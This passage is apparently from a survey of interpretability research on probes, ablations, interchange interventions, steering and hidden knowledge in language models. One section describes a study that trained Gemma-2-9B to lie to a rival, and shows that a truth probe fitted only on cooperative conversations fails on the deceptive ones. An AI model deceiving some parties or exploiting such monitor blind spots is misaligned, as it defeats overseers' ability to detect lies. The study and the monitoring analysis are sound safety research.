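The mask flipped the most answers even though its training used no information about the model's output. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so this direction does affect the output. The results are therefore stronger evidence against ranking latents by their alignment with the probe's weights than against the probe itself. That ranking does not account for how active a latent is, much as ranking units by weight does not account for how the features vary in the data.

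The test was also biased towards the shared latents, because Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the output that they then measured. When they selected latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent for shared latents and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. The share of answers that flipped rose to 31 per cent with 96 shared latents removed, then fell to 10 per cent with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way.

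These flips may have little to do with deception. Before the ablation, Gemma answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements and was right 40.3 per cent of the time, whereas a model that followed the instruction perfectly would never have been right. Removing 16 shared latents lowered accuracy to 33.0 per cent. It changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction. Most of this imbalance was inevitable because the model had rarely said "False", but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12.1 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent of "False" answers). The latents evidently push the model towards the word "True", but it is much less clear that the model uses them to work out which answer would be a lie.

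Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their evidence comes from one model, layer, autoencoder and task. They also tried the method on a probe for cheating in code in Qwen3-8B, but the attempt failed a preliminary check because the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's score. Ablating latents cannot show whether a model uses a signal that the latents mostly fail to capture.

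### Removing a property that the task requires

In amnesic probing, a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret if the task clearly needs the removed property. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses verb agreement. The researchers masked "goes" in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave it a higher probability than "go". Choosing the right form reliably requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural. The paper calls an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can read it but the model doesn't rely on it.

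Lasri and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical number from either the subject noun or the position of the masked verb, one layer at a time. Removing it from the noun made BERT less accurate at choosing the verb only in layers up to the eighth, while removing it from the verb position did so only after the ninth. They conclude that BERT passes the information from the noun to the verb between its third and eighth layers. But a linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly in every layer, so the noun's features still carried it in the last few layers, where BERT no longer needed it to choose the verb.

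The choice of directions to remove also mattered. Lasri and colleagues trained separate probes on nouns and on verbs, and the directions the probes learned were nearly perpendicular in later layers. Removing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, and removing the noun directions from the masked verb had little effect. A probe trained on both kinds of word could read number from both, but removing its directions affected the noun and hardly affected the masked verb, a difference that its high accuracy on both did not predict.

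They also blocked attention between positions to trace how the information reaches the verb. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the direct connection from verb to noun over a range of layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40. Most of the information therefore seems to reach the verb through other words. A probe could also find grammatical number in those words, where it would be reading information that is being passed to the verb.

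### Changing a property instead of removing it

As noted earlier, switching number from singular to plural gives a more specific prediction than removing it, because the model should then consistently choose the wrong verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this in BERT. They used repeated probes to find up to eight perpendicular directions for number, b₁ to b_k, and changed each feature vector h as follows:

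h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k)

Here λⱼ measures how far h extends along direction bⱼ. Setting α = 1 removes these components, as in ordinary INLP, while setting α = 2 reverses their signs.

BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7 per cent of the test sentences. After Hao and Linzen altered the features at every position in layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6 per cent. General damage would have moved accuracy towards 50 per cent, so an error rate this high means that the later layers processed the altered features as if the subject had the opposite grammatical number.

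These figures come from α = 5, which reverses the sign of the components and makes them four times as large. The resulting values may be well outside the normal range. Hao and Linzen report the same overall pattern for smaller values of α, though the effects were weaker. To check for side effects, they also altered words other than nouns and verbs. Changing these words along the number directions didn't impair BERT's predictions for them, while changing them along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, 52.8 times as high. Some of this difference may arise because these words have small components along the number directions, so the formula would barely move them.

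The experiment also shows that redundancy can hide a network's use of information. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" indicates that the main verb should be singular. Changing the features of "author" in layers 0 to 6 reduced accuracy almost to zero. In "The author that admires the teacher is happy", the verb "admires" also indicates that the author is singular. Changing "author" alone had no effect in this sentence, and neither did changing both words, because other positions had picked up the information. Hao and Linzen therefore warn that their method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding but can never show that it doesn't.

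An interchange intervention changes a property by running the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copying some of the source's activations into the run on the base. If those activations carry the property and the network uses it, the output should change as though the base had the source's value. This method doesn't assume that opposite values of a property are represented as mirror images.

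*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a task in which this prediction is easy to work out. A network receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. A simple algorithm would first compute B₁, whether the first pair is the same, then B₂, whether the second pair is the same, and finally whether B₁ equals B₂. Suppose the base input is (cat, cat; dog, fox), so the correct answer is "no", and the second pair of the source input is (owl, owl). If the network uses some of its features as B₂, copying them from the source should change the answer to "yes". Copying them from a source whose second pair is (hen, owl) should change nothing, even though both animals differ from those in the base. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts how often the network's output matches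 the algorithm's. If the outputs match in both kinds of case, the results are hard to explain as damage to the network caused by the copying.

An interchange can show that features influence an output without showing how. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) traces number from the subject noun to the verb by patching the latents of sparse autoencoders. It calls the links from a latent to the choice of verb "fuzzy" because the latent may act on the verb directly, through other latents, or both. Finding the route requires patching the intermediate latents as well.

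### When an intervention opens an unused pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises the more serious objection that copying activations along a direction can change the output by activating a pathway the network doesn't use on real inputs.

A network with three units is enough to show how. Let y be +1 or −1. Units h₁ and h₃ both equal y, and h₂ is 0 for every input. The next layer computes

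s = h₃ + 1.5h₂

and answers "yes" when s is positive. It ignores h₁, and h₂ never varies, so in practice the answer depends only on h₃.

A probe along the direction that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight predicts y perfectly, because of h₁. A "no" input has features (−1, 0, −1). Replacing its component along this direction with the component from a "yes" input changes the features to (0, 1, −1), so s = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the answer flips to "yes". The component differs between the two inputs because of h₁, which the next layer ignores, but replacing it also changes h₂, which is normally 0. An interchange on h₁ or h₂ alone would not change the answer.

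Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models, both with sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John and when the models recalled facts. They also described a case in which the method found a direction that the model did use, so they didn't reject interchange interventions altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations that researchers would intuitively accept. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

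This reply is partly right. A direction found from data will usually include some component that the next layer ignores, so finding such a component is not enough to discredit an explanation. But the three-unit example still shows that a flipped answer alone can't prove use. Two checks would expose the problem in that example. The first is to compare the altered features, (0, 1, −1), with those that real inputs produce, and they are unlike any of them. The second is to replace the component along the same direction with its average, which is zero. This leaves s at −0.25 for "no" inputs and 0.25 for "yes" inputs, so the scores shrink but no answer changes, even though an interchange along that direction flips every answer.

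### Steering

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied it to the language in which a model writes. For each layer, Srivastav found a direction d that separated sentences in two languages, measured the average distance Δ between the languages along it, and then changed the activations:

h′ = h + αΔd

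Steering with α = 1 moves the features by the typical difference between the languages. In the 24-layer model Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 produced text in which 99.4 per cent of the characters were Chinese. A step of the same length in a random direction produced 2.7 per cent. Each of four larger models, from four different families, switched languages completely in both directions for at least one combination of layer and strength.

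Without intervention, Chinese characters made up 89.0 per cent of the output for Chinese prompts. Removing the language direction in an early or middle layer barely changed this figure, and only removing it at the last layer reduced the figure sharply, to 17.6 per cent. Srivastav concludes that the direction is causally useful but not strictly necessary, and is probably one part of a wider representation of language.

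That is a reasonable conclusion, but other explanations also fit the results in the early and middle layers. Later layers may recompute the language from the prompt or repair the loss in some other way. The contrast between steering and removal also resembles the three-unit example, in which an interchange flipped the answer and ablation didn't. A step five times the normal distance is more likely to push the features out of their usual range, so the most persuasive cases use smaller steps. For example, steering the same model from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20 succeeded completely with α = 1 and produced little repetition.

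Stronger steering can also destroy other abilities. Without steering, the model answered 92.0 per cent of 200 multiple-choice science questions correctly. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese in 98.0 per cent of cases and reduced its accuracy to 80.5 per cent, mostly because some of its answers no longer had a valid format. With strong steering, all its output contained Chinese, which would look like an improvement if only language were measured, but none of it contained a valid answer.

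Researchers can also start by choosing a direction for its effect on the output. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for an axis for grammatical number in six language models with up to 32 billion parameters. It computes how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs responds to small changes in the final position's features, and combines these responses over 600 prompts. To steer the model, it reflects the features across this axis, but only where the model is likely to produce a verb that must agree. This method doesn't assume that the most readable direction is also the most influential. But it still requires a separate test of whether the chosen direction carries information about number on ordinary inputs, because a direction can influence the output without carrying any information, as h₂ does in the three-unit example.

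### Representation as information plus use

Philosophers have long argued that a state must do more than correlate with something in order to represent it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this view into three criteria for neural networks. A set of activations represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property;
2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
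3. it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

These criteria separate two cases that an ablation score may not distinguish. The unused copy of a feature carries information about the label, but it doesn't represent the label because the network doesn't use it. The noise-cancelling feature doesn't represent the label either, because it carries no information about the label by itself, even though its classifier needs it.

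To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about the property in the activation h, leave everything else alone, and check whether the system does its task less well. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention a must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in, where H is the uncertainty of the probe's prediction. Probes for other properties should give almost the same predictions as before. This is close to the completeness and selectivity discussed earlier, but the choice of probes now has a reason. If only a linear output layer follows, for example, then only linear probes are plausible stand-ins, and linear concept erasure is the right kind of removal. In earlier layers, Harding treats the choice as an open problem.

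The third criterion concerns errors. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could test this by changing the activation until the stand-in probes label "waltzes" a noun. If BERT then classified the sentence as grammatical, misrepresentation would explain the mistake. A probe alone can't provide this explanation, because if it labels "waltzes" a verb, the error may be in the probe rather than in BERT.

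Yetman (2025) agrees in *Representation in large language models* that representation requires information and a causal role in behaviour, but objects to two parts of Harding's account. Harding ties representation to a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain a driver's ability to get between any two points in the city. Yetman also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, because accurate representations don't always lead to success and inaccurate ones sometimes do. A driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other road, and a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost.

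Harding's narrower claim is easier to defend with experiments. Lasri and colleagues showed that BERT uses number to choose verbs, but that result doesn't establish whether it uses the same encoding to interpret a pronoun. Testing the broader claim would require several tasks.

Like Hao and Linzen, Yetman warns that an intervention's failure to change a network's behaviour is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since redundant causes can produce the same behaviour. Yetman proposes running the model repeatedly on the same input and removing the possible causes in turn.

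One of Yetman's main examples is a language model trained on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. A linear probe could read from its activations whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers added a direction to the activations that switched a square from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. Late in a game, however, the model often determines its next move in an earlier layer than the one where it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move. A probe for the board can therefore succeed in a layer where the choice of move no longer depends on the board.

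### The same dispute about the brain

Neuroscientists faced this problem before researchers began to probe language models. They scan people's brains while showing them pictures, then train a classifier to predict from the scans what each person saw. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argued against what they called the decoder's dictum, the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what brain activity represents. A classifier may use patterns that aren't available to the rest of the brain.

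One proposal for strengthening the inference that the brain uses what a decoder reads is to link the decoder to behaviour. If people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from a classifier's boundary, the classifier is more likely to be picking up something the brain uses. This evidence is still correlational, because both the distance and the response speed could depend on a third factor, such as how clear the picture was. Researchers who study artificial networks can intervene on any activation and repeat the same input as often as they like, so they have less reason to stop at correlation.

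*Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, adds usability as a condition between presence and use. One brain area can use information in another only if that information can reach it in time and in a suitable form. Without such a connection, even a perfectly readable pattern would play no part in producing behaviour. Yetman is less strict and counts information as exploitable by the network if a carefully chosen simple probe can decode it, arguing that a deep network can learn any function that a simple probe can learn. But the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, and in the three-unit example they give h₁ a weight of zero. The probe's success therefore shows only that some later layer could have learned to read h₁.

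### What a monitor needs and what an explanation needs

Some probes serve as monitors. An operator might run one alongside a language model to flag answers that contradict what the model's activations indicate is true. Such a probe can work even if the model never uses the features the probe reads, as long as the relation between those features and the property the probe predicts stays the same in every situation where the operator relies on the probe.

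High accuracy on familiar examples doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned to detect the intended property. Yetman describes probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on a LLaMA model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably learned something that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

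*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe used as a monitor can fail because of the examples it was trained on. In a simple game, a model sees a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

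With allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so no amount of data from those conversations can show which one a probe has learned to read. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe that reads the required answer gets the true bit wrong. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't compare the probes using equal numbers. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may just have read a stored copy of it.

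In a related experiment, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 instructions to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on ally conversations for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A single probe, fitted under one reference instruction and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under the instruction with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. The spread among the refitted probes could easily have been mistaken for a change in the model. An operator will be running the fixed probe, so its score is the relevant one for them.

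Jayabahu makes no claim about whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, and a monitor doesn't require one. But whether the model uses that direction may still affect how well the monitor works after further training. Disrupting features that a model relies on tends to hurt its performance, which gives those features some protection that features merely happening to carry a property lack. In Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task, the irrelevant "c" became harder to detect in smaller networks, although those networks did their own task equally well. An operator who moves a monitor to a smaller or retrained model therefore has to test it again, especially if there is no evidence that the old model used what the monitor read.

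Explaining a model's decision requires evidence that the model uses the information a probe can read. If someone says that a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's ethnicity, a probe that reads ethnicity from the model's features doesn't prove the claim. The model may encode ethnicity without using it, as Ravichander and colleagues' networks did with tense. If the claim is true, the decision should change when the features indicate a different ethnicity and everything else stays the same. Correcting the model by editing those features requires the same evidence, because editing features that only the probe reads would make the probe's output look better without changing the model's decisions.

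## If the output no longer shows a feature, is the information gone?

A network can encode a property without using it, so an output that doesn't show the property is weak evidence that the features lack it. The output layer may ignore the relevant features, other features may outweigh them, or the threshold may be too high for them to change the output. To find out, a researcher has to test the features themselves, usually by refitting the last layer or training a probe.

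### Bird features behind a background classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied image classifiers that seemed to have learned the wrong thing. In their main dataset, Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had an average accuracy of 98.1 per cent, but only 74.9 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

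They then froze the encoder, discarded the output layer and trained a new one on a small set of other images, in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell to 94.2 per cent. A leading method that trains the whole network to do well on the worst combination reached 91.4 per cent there. The frozen encoder therefore already had bird features good enough for a linear classifier to identify the birds.

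The network may have had these features before it saw Waterbirds, because it started with weights trained on ImageNet. A second set of experiments used small networks without pretrained weights. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and got every image in the worst group wrong. A refitted linear classifier could still identify the harder picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It could not do so for cars and trucks unless at least 1 per cent of the training images broke the pattern, which suggests that the information is sometimes missing when the output doesn't show a feature.

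The refitted layer's success is little evidence of whether the original output layer gave the bird features any weight. Another test shows that it did. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the whole original network and put the birds on a plain grey background. Accuracy on the worst group was 93.7 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent on the usual backgrounds. For a network trained without any mismatched images, it was 94 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent. The original output layer could already recognise the birds, but the background had overridden them, much as gender overrode profession in Marks and colleagues' classifier.

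They also found that the network's logits were roughly the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. If the bird adds 2 to the score of the correct class and the background adds 3 to the score of the other class, the network gets the image wrong, but on a grey background the bird's contribution determines the answer.

A new output layer can only reweight features that the encoder already computes. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape, and on images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape only 21.4 per cent of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4 per cent. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested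 last-layer retraining on medical data and found that the retrained classifier remained susceptible to misleading features. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes the method as the state of the art for improving accuracy on the group a classifier handles worst.

### A suppressed output in a small autoencoder

In a large network, nobody knows exactly how the features store a property. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a model small enough to trace every contribution. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input has 16 features. Each is present 10 per cent of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The encoder compresses them into four numbers, h = Ex, and the decoder computes

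x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

where E and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Sixteen features have to share four dimensions, so they overlap. In the main experiments, two of them, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Erasing B's direction from the hidden state, with LEACE for example, would therefore erase A as well.

Samanta and colleagues trained the decoder to reconstruct all 16 features. They then kept the encoder frozen and continued training the decoder with a penalty on its output for feature B. That output fell almost to zero, and its AUROC for detecting B was 0.505, about the same as guessing. When they restored a single number, B's bias, from a copy saved before the suppression, AUROC rose to an average of 0.815 across 100 models.

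For a linear classifier, changing the constant never affects AUROC. It does here because the ReLU comes after the bias. Suppose B adds its strength to its own score, A subtracts its strength, and suppression has set the bias to −2. With a strength of 0.5, the outputs are:

| Input | Score before the ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with the bias back at 0 | Absolute value of the suppressed score |
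|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A only | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The suppressed scores are still in the right order, but the ReLU turns them all into zeros. Restoring the bias raises the scores above zero again for inputs with B.

The repair in the last column, taking the absolute value, fails. It makes the output large when B is present, but even larger when only A is present. In the trained models, this repair had an AUROC of 0.159. Testing only inputs that contain B would make it look successful, so a test for recovered information has to include inputs that lack the feature.

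Even with the bias restored, B's output detected only 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B, at a threshold that produced about 1 per cent false alarms. One reason is that A and B cancel in the hidden state. An input with A at 0.3 has the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

### What a frozen encoder guarantees

The experiment's design partly guarantees this recovery. Because the encoder is frozen, each input has the same hidden state before and after suppression, so any information the state held about B is still there. Restoring B's decoder weights along with its bias therefore reproduces the original output exactly. In a separate set of 30 models, restoring both raised AUROC from 0.504 back to its original 0.853. Samanta and colleagues say the recovery does not show that networks learn to preserve suppressed features.

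In the same 30 models, restoring only the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820, while restoring only the weights gave 0.557. The design did not guarantee that the bias alone would be enough. Suppression evidently worked mainly through the bias and left weights that still ranked the inputs fairly well. This was less true of models that learned their own arrangement of features, with A and B not forced into opposite directions. In those models, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression.

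B's output fell to zero only because the network used a ReLU, which cuts off negative values. With GELU, a smoother function that doesn't cut them off at zero, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.851, so comparing these small outputs still detected B about as well as before.

### When the encoder also trains

The result changed when the encoder was also trained during suppression. The table gives AUROCs for the same 30 starting models, with the encoder either frozen or trained at the same rate as the decoder. The tree probe combines many small decision trees, which test whether features lie above or below chosen values.

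| Test for B after suppression | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| B's output with the old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Tree probe on the hidden state | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Tree probe after adding a little noise | 0.915 | 0.502 |

By the first two tests, B is gone from the trained encoder, but the tree probe still detects it. The length of B's encoder weights had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023. The tree probe may be able to use such small weights because about a fifth of the inputs contain none of the other 15 features. In those inputs, the hidden state is exactly zero without B and slightly different from zero with B, and a tree can place its cut-offs right beside zero. By a simple calculation, separating only these cases would give an AUROC of about 0.68. This would also explain why noise with a tenth of the hidden state's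 typical size was enough to stop the probe from detecting B.

Samanta and colleagues found that the shrinkage came mainly from training on the other 15 outputs, rather than from the penalty on B's output. They took models that had gone through suppression with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and trained it on one part of the task at a time. Training on B's output alone reduced the length of B's weights only to 0.1756, while training on the other 15 outputs reduced it to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, the length stayed at 0.2, because a feature that is always zero gives its own weights no training signal.

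B is independent of the other features, so it can't help to reconstruct them, but it does disturb the four numbers they share. If v is B's contribution to the hidden state, the average error on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is 16, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden state. The second term is never negative, so training on the other outputs shrinks v in every direction they respond to. The formula assumes that the decoder stays fixed and that B doesn't affect which ReLUs are active. While B's own output still needs B, there is a pull the other way. In a control without the suppression penalty, a linear probe still detected B with an average AUROC of 0.784 after the encoder had trained.

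A silenced feature may thus fade during later, unrelated training. If B had helped to predict the other features, training would have favored keeping it in the encoder. Samanta and colleagues' evidence comes from very small networks with artificial data, and they do not claim that language models behave the same way.

### Facts that a language model does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more facts than they express. They defined knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks possible answers to a question:

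K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade every answer. The external scores were the probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model called the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it read the question and an answer. They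 trained this probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with one right and one wrong answer.

The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge an answer, so the researchers recovered some of the information missing from the models' answers by putting the question differently.

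For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Luck can explain few of these cases because, judging by the paper's counts, each question about spouses had more than 200 different candidate answers, although many were probably easy to reject.

For example, when asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 0.761 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, and 0.012 to "Volvo". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, but scored them only 0.465 and 0.080. It would therefore have rejected every answer if used as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

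The practical gain was modest. The models' default answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples gave 22.3 per cent, and choosing with the probe gave 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the true answer to any set of candidates that lacked it, choosing with the probe gave 32.0 per cent, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't add it.

Larger models seem to have a similar problem with recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encode 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but fail to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. When the models reason before answering, the failure rate drops to 11 or 12 per cent.

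### Hidden knowledge or a misplaced threshold?

Some information that seems hidden inside a model is already in its logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument absent from the probe's training data. These results alone don't show that the information was missing from the logits.

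But the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89 without any probe. All the differences were on the "yes" side of zero, so the original model also had a misplaced threshold. Subtracting one constant, chosen on other forms of argument, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the probe with the logits to find the fault. If both rank the cases well but the model's answers are useless, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the output layer is failing to use information that the features contain. If neither does, there is no sign that the features contain an answer that the output fails to show. They found this when they asked the model to follow long paths through a grid, where the AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the logits.

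They conclude that most so-called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their yes-or-no experiment supports this for yes-or-no tasks, but a misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on rankings. Another of their findings casts more doubt on that result. When models wrote free answers, ten surface features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states did. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also had access to the wording of each answer. In the bus example, a preference for answers that repeat a word from the question would have been enough to favour "Volvo". Gekhman and colleagues mainly compared their probe with the model's output probabilities, so their results don't show how well the wording alone would have predicted correctness.

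### What the logits still carry

An answer is only a small part of what an output layer computes. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to predict details of the scene from the hidden states and from sets of logits for the answer word. They used the logits of words that had ever scored highest in the training data. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where L is the number of layers, which ranged from 33 to 41 across the models tested.

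| What the probe could read | Colour of the object asked about | Its size | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| 2 logits, "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| L logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 2L logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| 15L logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| 15L logits, with only the top 20 visible for each answer | 48% | 67% | 1.55 |

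The logits of words the model was never likely to say carry a great deal of information about colour, even though the two logits that decide the answer carry almost none. This is possible because each logit is a weighted sum of the model's final features. A vocabulary has far more words than the model has final features, so the full list of logits usually determines those features. The experiment shows that a few dozen logits can be enough to recover colour.

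Some of the probes' success with colour must come from the question, which often names the colour. But the probes could also predict details the question left out, such as the size of the sphere, from about L/2 logits. The output therefore contained this information, although the visible answer was only "yes".

Fedzechkina and colleagues warn that users could extract private details of an image in this way. The last row best reflects that risk, because many commercial services reveal at most 20 logits. Probes limited to so few logits were much less accurate but still did better than guessing, and in some tests they needed only 100 queries for training.

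### Does the model know what only a probe can extract?

A network doesn't necessarily know something just because a classifier can read it from the activations. The colour of the sphere was already in the picture, and in the language models that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, the activations almost always determine the whole prompt. If being readable were enough, a model would know everything that a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute from the prompt.

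The facts in Gekhman and colleagues' study are a better case, because neither the prompt nor the probe's training questions contained them. Training could teach the probe what a correct answer looks like in the activations, but not facts such as who married whom. Unless the wording revealed the answer, the information came from the model. Arithmetic is harder to judge, because the prompt contains the numbers and a probe might learn to do the calculation itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the right result when the model gave a wrong one. The paper settles on an intermediate explanation, that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

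Gekhman and colleagues compare their models to people with a word on the tip of the tongue. We usually say that someone who can't recall a name but recognises it at once knows it. But that person recognises the name themselves, whereas in the experiment the researchers supply the answer and a separate classifier recognises it. The comparison fits better when the model itself labels the right answer as correct in response to a prompt.

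*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test that needs no probe. It gives the model the first token of the answer, which may be only part of a word, and lets the model produce the rest. Since the hint reveals part of the answer, a control uses the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable before the hint.

Knowing a fact also normally involves knowing related facts. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves this out. By their measure, a model could know perfectly that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France.

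It seems best to say that a model knows a fact only if it can use the fact in some output, perhaps after a hint, a different question or more time to reason. By that standard, the model that always said "yes" knew many of the right verdicts, because four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 81.9 per cent. If a probe can read a fact but no prompt brings it out, the model stores information about the fact, but calling this knowledge suggests an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

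The choice of word makes no difference to someone who has to delete private data from a model. Anyone with access to the activations can train a probe, so data that only a probe can extract may still leak.
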